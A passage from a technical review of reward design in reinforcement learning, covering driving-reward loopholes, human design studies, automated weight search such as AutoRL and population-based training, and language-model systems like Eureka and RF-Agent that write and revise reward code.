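For the second check, Knox and colleagues calculated the total reward for a car that stays parked and for one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. The reward in the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre of progress. On a 1-kilometre route, the car that crashes earns about 500 points for distance and 3 for speed, and loses about 2 for leaving its lane. The penalty for total collision damage is 0.00002. The car that crashes therefore earns 501 points in total, compared with 0 for the parked car.

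Two rewards passed this check, so Knox and colleagues asked how many crashes each would tolerate. They looked for the proportion $p$ of successful trips at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

For a reward designed for crossing intersections, the three returns are −1, 0.8 and −10.1, which gives $p \approx 0.835$, or about five successful trips per crash. The other reward, for driving through crowds, is stricter and requires about 25 successful trips per crash on 40-metre routes. It would still favour driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers estimate drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 do.

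The calculations depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, and leave out discounting. One of the seven rewards that ranked the crash higher was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The checks are also based on what the reward favours, which may differ from what the trained cars did. But the margins are so large that more careful assumptions probably wouldn't reverse the main finding.

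A designer might defend a small crash penalty by arguing that an untrained agent crashes constantly and, with a realistic penalty, may learn that the safest policy is not to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. With either method, the agent finishes training on the intended reward.

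Knox and colleagues suspect that trial and error explains the lack of catastrophic loopholes, because designers would notice a car driving in circles and change the reward. A preference for crashing over staying parked is harder to notice, since a car that has learned to drive well may rarely face that choice.

### Other tasks and other designers

The grid study by Booth and colleagues covers one small world in which everyone agrees on the objective. All but one of the participants were students, and a complete training run on the researchers' computer took about three minutes with DDQN and eight and a half with A2C. At that speed, a participant could finish about six A2C runs in a session. With more time, some participants would probably have noticed an agent that never left the water. The driving review suggests that more time does not remove every fault, but it covers only finished rewards,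 not how their designers arrived at them.

Two small studies have since tested whether designers do better when they can see how well a reward agrees with human judgement. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) use a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person picks the better trajectory in each pair, and the program checks whether it also has the higher return. Without ties, the score is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs. It requires no training runs, and potential-based shaping does not affect it if the trajectories in each pair start from the same state.

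In one of their examples, a safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes otherwise has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably rank that pair the other way but agree with the reward on the other five pairs, which gives a score of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The score gives every pair equal weight, which is a weakness here because the one disagreement is about safety.

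Eleven practitioners, many of whom had taken part in the earlier study, chose between pairs of rewards for the Hungry-Thirsty world with and without the score. They picked the reward that led to better learning 65% of the time without the score and 93% of the time with it. Without it, 55% of them did no better than chance. However, Muslimani and colleagues produced the "human" ranking from the task metric, which also determined the right answers. The experiment therefore shows that people can use a reliable ranking, but it doesn't show whether a real client would supply one.

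Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) moved to a harder task in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. Another 11 practitioners, all with a master's degree or doctorate, set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to touch down between two flags. They watched 15 pairs of video clips in which an expert had marked the better landing, and saw the return of each clip under their current weights. They could not train an agent, because that would have taken too long.

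The five participants without the alignment score changed their weights about 50 times on average, and agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in 20% of attempts. The six who saw the score averaged 44 changes, and their agents succeeded in 63% of attempts. The difference is statistically significant, but the groups are small. The standard error in the first group was also 20 percentage points, as it would be if one person's reward always worked and the other four never did. Even with the score, a designer with relevant training and a fixed list of terms could easily end up with a reward that did not work.

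In *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025), people with no background in AI did better than expected. They specified simple tasks about as accurately with rewards as with goals, although they strongly preferred goals. The tasks had no randomness, so participants did not have to weigh risks such as becoming thirsty on the way to food. The standard for a correct reward was also more lenient than the grid study's validity test, requiring only that the intended behaviour be one of the optimal ones. Even a reward that is zero everywhere meets this standard, though Rani and colleagues classify it separately as underspecified because the agent may do something else entirely.

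## Population search over reward weights

AutoRL, which Faust and colleagues presented at a workshop in 2019, keeps the terms of an existing reward, such as forward speed and staying alive, and searches only for their weights. It tries up to 1,000 rewards and trains a new agent on each, whereas the experts in the Hungry-Thirsty study by Booth and colleagues tried about four rewards each.

### How AutoRL chooses weights

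The search runs up to 100 training jobs at once and works as follows:

1. Draw 100 lists of weights at random and start training an agent on each.
2. When an agent finishes, run its policy for 50 trajectories and average the task objective over them.
3. Store the weights with their score, and keep the policy if it is the best so far.
4. Use all the stored scores to choose a new list of weights, and train a new agent on it from scratch.
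5. Stop after 1,000 agents and return the best policy.

With 100 agents training in parallel, the search takes about ten times as long as one ordinary training run but uses 1,000 times as much computation.

Faust and colleagues call this evolutionary, and a population of agents does compete on the task objective. But the fourth step has no parents and no mutation. A method called a Gaussian-process bandit proposes the new weights. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that estimates an unknown function from a limited number of measurements. For any untested weights $\theta$, it gives a predicted score $\mu(\theta)$ and a measure of uncertainty $\sigma(\theta)$. The uncertainty is small near weights that the search has already tried and large far away from them. In its standard form, the bandit part of the method then picks

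$$\theta_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_\theta\; \left[\mu(\theta) + \kappa\,\sigma(\theta)\right]$$

where $\kappa$ sets how much the search values uncertainty. Suppose the model predicts a distance of 100 metres, give or take 5, for weights close to an earlier winner, and 90 metres, give or take 20, for weights unlike any tried so far. With $\kappa = 1$, the unfamiliar weights score 110 against 105, so the search tries them next. If they turn out badly, the uncertainty in that region falls and the search moves elsewhere.

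### Results on four simulated bodies

The benchmark used the Ant (a four-legged body), Walker (two legs, moving in a plane), Humanoid and Humanoid Standup tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The rewards had weights for achievement, control cost, impact cost and survival, except that Walker had no impact term. Faust and colleagues trained agents with PPO and with SAC, an algorithm that reuses stored experience and encourages varied actions. Each SAC agent trained for 2 million steps. Each PPO agent trained for about 20 million steps on Ant and Walker and 158 million on the two humanoid tasks. At 0.015 seconds a step, 1,000 PPO agents on Humanoid add up to about 75 years of simulated time.

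AutoRL was compared with two baselines. The hand-tuned baseline and AutoRL both used the default hyperparameters, which are learning settings such as the learning rate and the discount factor. The second baseline searched for better hyperparameters. That search and AutoRL's own search both ran on Vizier, a Google optimisation service.

When the objective was distance travelled (or height, for Standup), AutoRL beat hyperparameter tuning on all four tasks with SAC. The gains were fairly small on the simpler tasks, but on Humanoid AutoRL scored nearly six times as high as the baseline, a gain of 489%. With PPO, AutoRL beat hyperparameter tuning on Walker and Humanoid but not on Ant or Standup, where it beat only the hand-tuned baseline. The paper also reports a 64% gain on Humanoid, apparently for PPO. Some AutoRL agents learned more slowly than the baselines and reached their best performance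 only near the end of training, so a search with shorter runs might have rejected them.

The distance comparison gives AutoRL an advantage because the agents in the hyperparameter search still trained on the standard reward, which puts heavy weight on staying upright, and no learning rate can correct that. Faust and colleagues also ran the whole experiment with the standard return as the objective, so the baseline agents trained on exactly the quantity they were scored on. AutoRL still did better on the same six of the eight combinations of task and algorithm, which is stronger evidence for reward search than the 489% figure.

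The winning weights for Humanoid suggest why it worked:

| Term | SAC, distance | SAC, standard return | PPO, distance | PPO, standard return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Control cost | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Impact cost | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| Staying alive | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

Staying alive has the smallest weight in every column, even where the search maximised a return that gives 5 points for each step alive. An agent trained on these weights gains much less by standing still, and one that learns to run without falling collects the alive bonus anyway. Four separate searches produced this result, so it is unlikely to be due to luck.

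The other weights differ much more between SAC and PPO. The best speed weight for distance was 0.91 with SAC and 0.19 with PPO. The two algorithms may need different rewards, as the work on reward overfitting would suggest, or the score may hardly depend on these weights. In Standup, the winning survival weight for the height objective was 0.97 with SAC and 0.02 with PPO. But Standup episodes never end early, so the survival term is a constant that cannot change which policy is optimal. A large weight in a winning reward therefore doesn't show that the term matters.

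The 50 trajectories measure one trained policy fairly accurately, but they don't show whether the same weights would work as well in a second training run. Faust and colleagues report no such reruns. The reward search and the hyperparameter baseline both benefit from picking the luckiest of many runs, so comparing them is fair in this respect, but the hand-tuned baseline had no such advantage.

They conclude that a simple objective can save engineering effort, because searches that optimized only distance or height did about as well as those that optimized the standard return. On Humanoid, the distance search produced the agents that travelled farthest. The saving is limited, because engineers had already worked out which terms these rewards needed.

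### Two ways of getting up

The choice of objective visibly changed the agent's behavior on Standup. With SAC and the height objective, the agent rose steadily to just above kneeling and stayed there. Only the agent with SAC and the standard return stood up fully, but it then repeatedly fell over and got up again.

The standard return adds up height at every step, so it doesn't distinguish much between these behaviours. A body that alternates between 1.4 metres and 0.2 metres, spending half its time at each, has an average height of 0.8 metres, slightly above the 0.75 metres of a body that holds a crouch. Most people wouldn't call either one standing up. An engineer who needs the robot to reach full height might prefer to start from the alternating policy, while one who wants to avoid damage would choose the crouch. The comparison shows that policies with similar scores can differ in ways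 that matter, but it rests on videos of a few policies, so it can't establish that either objective generally leads to one style.

### Reward weights or learning settings

Faust and colleagues suggest that when compute is limited, tuning the reward might work better than tuning the hyperparameters. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, tested this more carefully, running every search five times and retraining each winner with ten new random seeds. Their search method, DEHB, gives many candidates a short training run and promotes the best to runs three and then nine times as long. The total budget was equal to 133 full training runs for PPO and 80 for SAC, much smaller than AutoRL's.

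The experiments tuned the reward weights alone, the learning settings alone, or both together. In a fourth condition, DEHB tuned the learning settings with randomly drawn reward weights. The table gives median scores on the task objective, which is to travel far in Ant and Humanoid, to clean a table with a robot arm in Wipe, and to land quickly in Lunar Lander, where lower scores are better.

| Task and algorithm | Weights only | Settings only | Both | Settings tuned, weights random |
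|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, PPO | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,049 | 8,013 |
| Ant, SAC | 7,927 | 8,282 | 8,199 | 8,064 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 | 5,112 |
| Humanoid, SAC | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 | 5,913 |
| Wipe, SAC | 108 | 132 | 136 | 134 |
| Lunar Lander, PPO (lower is better) | 287 | 265 | 234 | 262 |
| Lunar Lander, SAC (lower is better) | 175 | 194 | 177 | 171 |

Tuning only the weights beat tuning only the settings in two of the seven rows. On Humanoid with SAC, where AutoRL had gained 489%, the advantage was 8%. The simulator, default settings and budget all differed, so the 8% does not refute the 489%, but it suggests that the size of the gain depended heavily on how poorly the baseline performed.

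Tuning the reward and the settings together was best or close to best in every row, and it usually matched the better of the two separate searches after about a third of the budget. Booth and colleagues had recommended joint search without testing it, and these results support that recommendation. However, Dierkes and colleagues did not test the common procedure of finding a reward first and then tuning the settings for it.

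Random weights did nearly as well as optimised ones on most tasks, and slightly better on Lunar Lander with SAC. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from trying many sets of weights and keeping the best, regardless of how they are generated.

To see how weights and settings interact, Dierkes and colleagues also mapped the score on Lunar Lander over a 100-by-100 grid of values for one reward weight and one learning setting, with ten PPO runs at each point. The best weight for distance to the landing pad varied greatly with the learning settings, while the best weight for tilting stayed close to zero throughout.

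They then changed the outer objective to the average score minus its standard deviation, which penalises unreliable policies. On Humanoid with SAC, the variation in a policy's score fell from 12% to 1% of the average, and the median score rose slightly, from 6,033 to 6,103. On Wipe, the penalty did not improve the results.

### Robots that navigate buildings

Before the MuJoCo benchmark, the same group used AutoRL to teach a wheeled robot to drive to a nearby goal and to follow a long path through a building (Chiang, Faust and colleagues, 2018, *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*). The robot sensed its surroundings with lidar, which measures distances with a laser. The sparse objectives were whether the robot reached the goal and what fraction of the points along the path it reached.

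Each attempt at a goal either succeeds or fails, but averaging many attempts gives a success rate, which is enough to rank rewards. The goals were easy and nearby, so at least some successes were likely. Each agent trained on a dense reward, which for driving to a goal had six weighted terms: time, distance to the goal, collisions, turning, clearance from obstacles and arrival.

This search used CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that shifts a probability distribution towards successful candidates and adjusts its spread to favour directions that led to improvement. After finding a reward, Chiang and colleagues kept it fixed and searched for the best neural-network layer sizes. In this second stage they ranked agents by that reward instead of by the original goal, so any mismatch between the two could have influenced the choice of network.

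Training 1,000 agents took 12 days. Each agent practised for 5 million steps, which at five steps per second would take a real robot more than 11 days of continuous driving. All the agents trained in one simulated floor plan of 23 by 18 metres with no moving obstacles.

In three larger simulated buildings, the path-following policy succeeded 98.7% of the time, compared with 88.3% for a hand-tuned policy and 80% for the best method without learning. The advantage was smaller for driving to a goal, at 89% against 86.5%, although the gap in the training environment was wide (0.90 against 0.54). The hand-tuned policies also twirled, switching between forward and reverse. This lengthened their paths and was risky because the lidar did not cover the area behind the robot. These comparisons measure the combined effect of the reward and the network search, so they don't show how much the reward alone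 contributed.

The winning weights would have been hard to guess. In the reward for driving to a goal, the penalty for a collision was 0.12, less than the 0.446 penalty for every time step, while the reward for arriving was 16.08. The robot's incentive to avoid walls came partly from a bonus of 0.671 per step for each metre of clearance. In the path-following reward, the collision penalty was 34.16. An engineer who checked only the collision penalty would probably have rejected the goal-driving reward, even though agents trained with it did well.

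On a real Fetch robot, the policies completed three runs, covering about 240 metres in total, without a collision. In four further trials, the robot got through a corridor only 0.3 metres wider than itself. The one observed failure involved obstacles too low for the lidar to detect, such as people's feet. These results are good evidence that the policies can transfer from simulation, but there were too few trials to estimate how often the robot would crash. *Long-Range Indoor Navigation with PRM-RL* (Francis, Faust and colleagues, 2020) later combined short-range policies with a planner that maps where they are reliable, so that a robot could cross whole buildings.

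### Changing the reward during training

AutoRL trains a new agent from scratch each time it tries new reward weights, whereas population-based training keeps the agents and changes their rewards as they learn. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki et al., 2018) applied this method to Capture the Flag, a mode of the video game Quake III Arena. Each of two teams tries to bring the other's flag back to its own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins.

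Agents took 4,500 actions per game and learned nothing when their only reward was for winning or losing. The researchers therefore listed 13 events, such as picking up the flag, tagging an opponent and losing a flag to the other team. Each agent had its own weight for each event. People decided which events were good or bad, and the initial sizes of the weights were random.

Thirty agents trained in parallel by playing with and against one another. From time to time, the program compared two agents, using ratings like those in chess to estimate which would win. If an agent's estimated chance of winning was low enough, it copied the other's policy, reward weights and learning settings. Each weight and setting then had a 5% chance of changing by 20% up or down, so on average fewer than one of the 13 reward weights changed per copy. The agent played at least 1,000 games before it could change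 again. A 20% change cannot reverse a weight's sign, so the search could not turn a penalty for losing a flag into a reward.

The weights shifted over about 450,000 games. Early on, agents received a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later this weight fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opposing capture both doubled. Agents also defended their home base more often late in training. The changing weights worked as a curriculum, so a new agent trained only on the final weights might not learn as well.

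The clearest test of the evolved rewards used a simplified game without opponents. Agents trained in a population with Quake's own points as their reward captured 14 flags per match. Agents with the same neural network and evolved rewards captured 23, and a network that worked on two timescales raised this to 37. However, Quake's points give zero for seven of the 13 events, including captures by the other team, so some of the improvement may come from the extra terms rather than their evolved weights.

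The full system won more often than strong human players. A later post, *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), reports that strong players won only 21% of games against agents with a built-in delay of 267 milliseconds, so fast reactions do not explain the result. But this is evidence about the whole system, and the reward was only one part of it.

Population-based training needs far fewer complete training runs than AutoRL, 30 instead of 1,000, because each new reward starts from a policy that can already play. However, this makes it harder to tell whether a reward is good. Agents copy the policy and the reward weights together, so mediocre weights can spread because they came from a skilled agent. The method also favours changes that help soon, a greediness that Jaderberg and colleagues list as a limitation. AutoRL trains a policy from scratch for every reward, which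 makes the scores easier to compare, and it produces a fixed reward that the engineer can reuse.

### Learning a reward by gradient

Both methods treat training as a black box: they try a reward and look at the score. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, instead calculate how a small change in the reward would affect the next policy update. Their agent adds a learned reward, produced by a neural network with parameters $\eta$, to the task reward. If $\phi$ stands for the policy's parameters, each round makes two updates:

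$$\phi' = \phi + \alpha\, \nabla_\phi J^{\text{task + learned}}(\phi), \qquad \eta' = \eta + \beta \left(\frac{\partial \phi'}{\partial \eta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\phi'} J^{\text{task}}(\phi')$$

The policy learns from both the task reward and the learned reward, but the method changes the learned reward only in the direction that improves the task reward. This extends Sorg's gradient method from agents that plan to agents that learn a policy. The method beat the same algorithm without a learned reward on all 15 Atari games tested, by more than 10% on nine of them. However, Zheng and colleagues reported its best result from up to 24 settings for each game, while the baseline kept its defaults. On five MuJoCo bodies whose rewards arrived only every 20 steps, they did not tune it for each task, and it helped on four and did worse on Ant. It needs only one training run per setting and can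 adjust thousands of parameters, which would be too many for AutoRL. But it accounts for the effect of only the next update, needs task rewards during training, and produces a neural network that an engineer cannot read as a list of weights.

### Later uses

*Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang, 2021) applied evolutionary search to rewards for Pong. A reward could be 0 or 1 in each of three areas of the screen, which gives eight possibilities. When the objective was to lose, the surviving reward was zero everywhere. An agent with no reward learns nothing, but an untrained agent loses almost every point anyway, so this reward met the objective. A high score alone therefore does not prove that a reward guides learning.

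Other researchers have applied these ideas to walking robots. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) describes a method that adapts reward weights while a 60-kilogram four-legged robot learns, so nobody has to tune them beforehand. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), an AI agent adjusted the weights for a four-legged robot in place of an engineer, over successive waves of experiments. Raising the weights for following a commanded speed increased the total reward to 174.1, but the robot's speed error was 0.282, worse than the best result of 0.263. The total rose because the weights were larger, so an outer loop that ranked candidates by their own training reward would have chosen one that followed the commanded speed less accurately.

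Population-based training is now a standard tool in robotics, although engineers often use it to tune learning settings instead of rewards. *Isaac Lab* (2025), a widely used simulation toolkit, includes it because some training runs stall while others with different settings progress quickly, especially with complex bodies and sparse rewards. *ADEPT* (2026) uses it to train robot hands, evolving PPO's settings along with those that control how much the simulation varies. An agent only slightly behind the leader gets new settings but keeps its policy, while one far behind also copies a better policy.

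All the black-box searches in this section start from a fixed list of numbers. Li, Tan and Wang point out in *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) that small numerical changes can adjust the constants in a reward program but cannot change its structure. They add that fitting a statistical model to such programs would take many training runs in advance. R*, a 2025 system they describe, alternates between changing the structure of a reward and searching for its numbers.

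## Language models that write and revise reward code

A search over programs can introduce new reward terms, which a search over weights cannot. A program can use any variable in the simulator, pass it through a function such as an exponential, or give a bonus for one event only after another has happened.

This freedom makes the search space much larger. Suppose a program uses three of 20 available measurements, transforms each with one of five functions, and assigns each a weight chosen from five values. About 18 million programs fit this description, compared with 625 settings of four weights. Most of these programs would teach an agent nothing useful. Genetic programming starts from random code, which worked in the Hungry-Thirsty world because there were only a few inputs to choose from. A large language model can start from plausible code instead. Because it has learned from a great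 deal of human-written code, it can usually infer what a variable measures from a name such as `fingertip_pos`.

In an early system, *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (2023), the model described the desired motion by filling in a template, then turned the description into calls to reward functions that people had written. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, let the model write the whole reward program, and built a version of the earlier system for comparison. For a humanoid that should run as fast as possible, that version produced three lines of reward code, which rewarded a torso height of 1.1 metres, a speed of 3.6 metres per second and a heading towards the target. An agent that ran faster than 3.6 metres per second would lose reward, and agents trained with this reward did no better than agents trained with a sparse one.

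### Eureka's loop

Eureka gives the language model a short description of the task and the part of the environment's source code that defines what the agent can observe. A script removes the rest of the code, including any existing reward. Eureka also gives the model general advice, none of it specific to the task, and has it write Python code that returns both the total reward and the value of each component.

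The model writes 16 programs independently. Some crash, but in every environment the first batch contained at least one that ran. Eureka trains one agent with PPO on each working program and scores the agent on the task objective. It then compiles written feedback on the best program in the batch, listing the value of every component and of the task objective at regular points during training. The prompt also includes instructions for using these numbers. If success stays near zero, the model should rewrite the whole reward. It should rescale, rewrite or drop a component that hardly changes, and rescale one that is much larger than the others.

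Next, the model writes 16 revisions of the best program. Each search lasts five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, so each task took up to 400 training runs. They then trained five new agents on the winning reward, so the reported score is not just the score of the luckiest run in the search.

Two experiments suggest that revision improves the rewards beyond the effect of extra attempts. Two rounds of 16 programs gave better rewards than one round of 32. When the feedback contained only the task score, without the values of the reward components, the average score relative to the human rewards fell by 28.6%, and the drop was larger for robots with many joints.

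### A reward program and its revision

One of Eureka's searches for a running humanoid produced this program in its second round, shown here without the formatting that the simulator requires:

```python
def reward(speed, height):
    return exp(speed) + exp(height)
```

During training, the speed term rose from about 1 to over 200, while the height term stayed between 3.0 and 3.4. The model concluded that the height term had little effect and that the reward needed better balance. Its revision divides both measurements by a constant and adds a penalty for large actions:

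```python
def reward(speed, height, action):
    return exp(speed / 5) + exp(height / 10) - exp(norm(action) / 5)
```

The task score, which measures forward speed, rose from 3.79 to 4.37. The new height term is unlikely to be the reason, because it is flatter than before and changes by only about 0.03 if the torso drops by 30 centimetres. The change to the speed term may matter more. Under the first program, a humanoid that alternates between 3 and 7 metres per second receives an average speed reward of 558 per step, while one that runs steadily at 5 receives 148. Under the revision, they receive 2.94 and 2.72. The first program strongly favoured short bursts over steady running, and the revision mostly removed this incentive. The penalty for large actions may also have helped. Some of the gain could be luck, because each score comes from one training run and the second program was the best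 of its batch.

Another revision shows that a program can be easy to read and still do something other than its description. For a robot hand that turns an object, the model added what it called a penalty for large angular velocities. When the angular speed $\omega$ is above 5, the penalty is

$$e^{-10(\omega - 5)}$$

This is close to 1 just above the threshold, but it falls to 0.37 at a speed of 5.1 and to 0.00005 at 6. The hand can avoid almost all of the penalty by spinning the object faster. Even so, the task score rose from 9.29 to 10.43. The outer loop selects programs by their scores, so it will keep a mislabelled term if the agent happens to do well.

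### Results in 2023

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, using the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Its rewards matched or beat the human-written ones on 24 tasks (83%), including all nine from IsaacGym and 15 of the 20 from Bi-DexHands, a benchmark in which two robot hands work together. Eureka's rewards improved on the human ones by 52% on average, after the researchers capped each task's relative score at 3 so a few very large ratios would not dominate. With the weaker GPT-3.5, Eureka still matched or beat the human rewards on most IsaacGym tasks.

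The best-known demonstration was a simulated hand that spun a pen between its fingers. The reward alone was not enough, so the researchers first trained a policy to turn the pen to random orientations, then trained it further, with the same reward, to pass through the fixed sequence of orientations that makes up one spin. A policy trained on the sequence from the start could not complete a single spin.

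### Later ways of organising the search

In each round, Eureka gives its language model only the best reward program from the previous round to revise. The model builds on that program even if an earlier round produced a better one, although Eureka returns the best program from all rounds as its final answer. Later systems give the model more of the search history.

REvolve, published in 2025, keeps a population of reward programs and asks the language model to mutate and combine them. People compare the behaviour of the trained agents, and the system turns their choices into Elo ratings, which rank the agents by the results of these pairwise comparisons. Because people judge the behaviour, REvolve can work on tasks such as natural-looking movement, for which nobody has a formula. The comparisons take human time, and the two later studies that compare REvolve with other systems replaced them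 with automatic feedback. Their results therefore measure how well REvolve's evolutionary search works, but not how useful its human comparisons are.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, arrange all the programs in a tree, where each program is a child of the one it revises. They decide which program to revise next with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. Starting at the root, the search repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value of

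$$\frac{Q - Q_{\min}}{Q_{\max} - Q_{\min}} + \lambda\left(\sqrt{\frac{2 \log (N_{\text{parent}} + 1)}{N}} + v\right)$$

Here $Q$ reflects the task scores of a program and its descendants, and $N$ counts how often the search has visited the program. The term $v$ comes from the language model's estimate of how closely the reward matches the way an expert would do the task. This estimate is useful early in the search, when every program may score close to zero. The weight $\lambda$ starts at 0.4 and falls to 0 during the search.

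Suppose program A has a rescaled score of 0.9 after 20 visits, program B has 0.6 after two, and their parent has 22 visits. If we ignore $v$, A gets 1.12 and B gets 1.31 at the start of the search, so the search tries B. Once $\lambda$ has fallen to 0.1, A gets 0.96 and B gets 0.78, so the search returns to A.

On each visit, the model writes eight new programs. Two change the structure of the chosen program, two change only its numbers, and two combine it with other high scorers. For the seventh, the model reviews the revisions that led to the chosen program, and for the eighth it tries to write one with a different structure. When Gao and colleagues kept only the prompts that change structure or numbers, performance fell by about a sixth on both tasks they tested.

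R2E, which Chang and colleagues presented in October 2026, uses a simpler memory, a pool of the five best programs found so far. From the second round, the language model works in three roles. The Explorer looks at two programs from the pool and tries to write something unlike them. The Guardian makes cautious changes to the best program, such as rescaling its terms, and the Evolver combines two programs. In the second round, the Explorer writes 12 programs and the other roles write two each. In the last round, the Guardian and the Evolver write eight each. On AllegroHand, where a robot hand turns an object, the Explorer's programs averaged a score of 4.9 and the Guardian's averaged 18.8. The Explorer's failures do little harm if it occasionally finds a new idea for the others to refine, but a search that judged the roles by their average scores would soon drop it.

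Increasing the pool from five programs to 16 lowered the score for Ant from 7.26 to 3.84, probably because the model more often started from poor programs. A pool of five was best on all four tasks tested. These tasks are also in the main comparison with other systems, so the choice of pool size may have given R2E a small advantage.

Chang and colleagues also varied the budget, and their results support Eureka's use of repeated revision. On all three tasks they tested, 40 programs written over five rounds did better than 48 written over three. Scores were still rising at the standard budget of 80 programs. On Ant, the search with 48 programs scored 5.76, below the human reward's 6.33, so whether the search beats the human reward depends partly on when it stops.

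### Cheap tests before full training

All these systems evaluate each program by training an agent with it. In *EvoNav*, Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026) try to rule out poor programs with less computation. They apply their method to a simulated robot that must reach a goal through a moving crowd.

EvoNav first tests candidate rewards without any training. A simple rule ranks a set of recorded trajectories, with successful ones first, then those that made progress, then collisions. Each candidate reward ranks the same trajectories by total reward, and EvoNav measures how well the two rankings agree with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings. This takes minutes on an ordinary processor. EvoNav then trains small policies on the surviving candidates and revises the rewards. It trains full policies only in the last stage.

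A reward can correlate highly with the rule's ranking and still contain a serious mistake. Suppose the rule ranks four trajectories from best to worst: reaching the goal, stopping close to it, stopping far away, and hitting someone. A reward that swaps the first two still has a correlation of 0.8, but an agent trained on it would learn to stop just short of the goal. The recordings also can't contain every trick that a trained agent might discover. The first test can therefore help discard bad rewards, but confirming a good one requires the later stages.

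With randomised pedestrians, EvoNav's final policy reached the goal in 93.2% of attempts, compared with 89.4% for CrowdNav++, which uses a hand-designed reward, and 86.7% for Eureka. It collided in 4.5% of attempts, compared with 7.9% for CrowdNav++. But its intrusion time ratio, which measures how much of the time the robot gets in people's way, was 7.71, compared with 4.18 for CrowdNav++ and 7.26 for Eureka. The hand-designed reward might therefore be preferable for a robot that pedestrians need to find comfortable, despite its higher collision rate.

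### How one task inflates the averages

Chang and colleagues compared four of these systems on six IsaacGym tasks, with the same language model, Qwen3-Max, and 80 candidate programs for each system. To combine tasks with different units, they converted each result into a normalised score,

$$\frac{\text{method} - \text{sparse}}{\text{human} - \text{sparse}}$$

which is 0 for an agent trained on the sparse reward and 1 for one trained on the human-written reward. The published averages are 1.46 for Eureka, 1.85 for REvolve, 2.15 for RF-Agent and 2.49 for R2E.

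R2E's scores average two and a half times those of the human rewards, but most of the excess comes from FrankaCabinet, in which a robot arm opens a drawer. The human reward scored only 0.123 on this task and R2E scored 1.000, the maximum, so the normalised score is 8.13, which contributes 1.36 to the six-task average. On Anymal, where a four-legged robot follows velocity commands, the human reward is already almost perfect, and a robot that made no errors would get only 1.01. An average of such ratios therefore mostly reflects the tasks on which the human reward is worst.

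The table shows the averages with and without the drawer task. It includes results from Gao and colleagues, who used GPT-4o and a seventh task, a running humanoid.

| System | Chang and colleagues, all tasks | Without the drawer | Gao and colleagues, all tasks | Without the drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| REvolve | 1.85 | 1.19 | 2.03 | 1.11 |
| RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 | 2.68 | 1.34 |
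| R2E | 2.49 | 1.36 | – | – |

The individual results for REvolve in the first study average 1.97, not the published 1.85, but this does not change its rank. Dropping an inconvenient task can be misleading, so the medians given here cover all six tasks in that study. An extreme score hardly affects these medians, which are 1.12 for Eureka, 1.19 for REvolve, 1.20 for RF-Agent and 1.28 for R2E.

Without the drawer task, RF-Agent still outperforms Eureka in both studies, while REvolve is slightly ahead of Eureka in the first and slightly behind it in the second. R2E beats the human reward on all six tasks in the first study, but the typical margin is tens of per cent. Some differences are also uncertain. On ShadowHand, another object-turning task, R2E scored 8.96 and the human reward 6.94, a gap of about 1.5 times the standard deviation between runs.

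The choice of language model can matter as much as the search method. When Gao and colleagues used the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, the averages without the drawer were 0.83 for Eureka, 0.88 for REvolve and 1.25 for RF-Agent. Only RF-Agent, with its tree search, beat the human rewards. With GPT-4o, Eureka beat them too, and tree search added less. Stronger models may further reduce the advantage of elaborate search, although R2E still led with Qwen3-Max.

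### Comparisons with expert rewards

The human rewards in these benchmarks come from the researchers who designed the tasks. For several reasons, outscoring those rewards does not necessarily show that a program designs rewards better than experts do.

The search selects rewards using the same metric that is later used to compare them with the original human-written rewards, whose designers may have had other aims as well. The metric for the IsaacGym humanoid measures only forward speed, but the environment code also has settings that penalize energy use and joints at their limits. A designer who includes these penalties accepts a slower robot in return for gentler movement, and the comparison counts the lower speed as a failure. A fairer test would also report energy use and joint strain.

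Ma and colleagues found direct evidence that speed is an incomplete measure of how well a humanoid runs. In a separate experiment, a person watched the humanoid after each round and described in plain language what was wrong. The first agent moved in squat jumps, the next waddled with its torso low, and the third hopped on one foot. The language model revised the reward after each comment, though at one point it dropped an earlier correction and the person had to ask for it again. Twenty students then compared videos of the final agent and the agent trained with the best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the agent trained with human feedback, even though it ran slightly slower.

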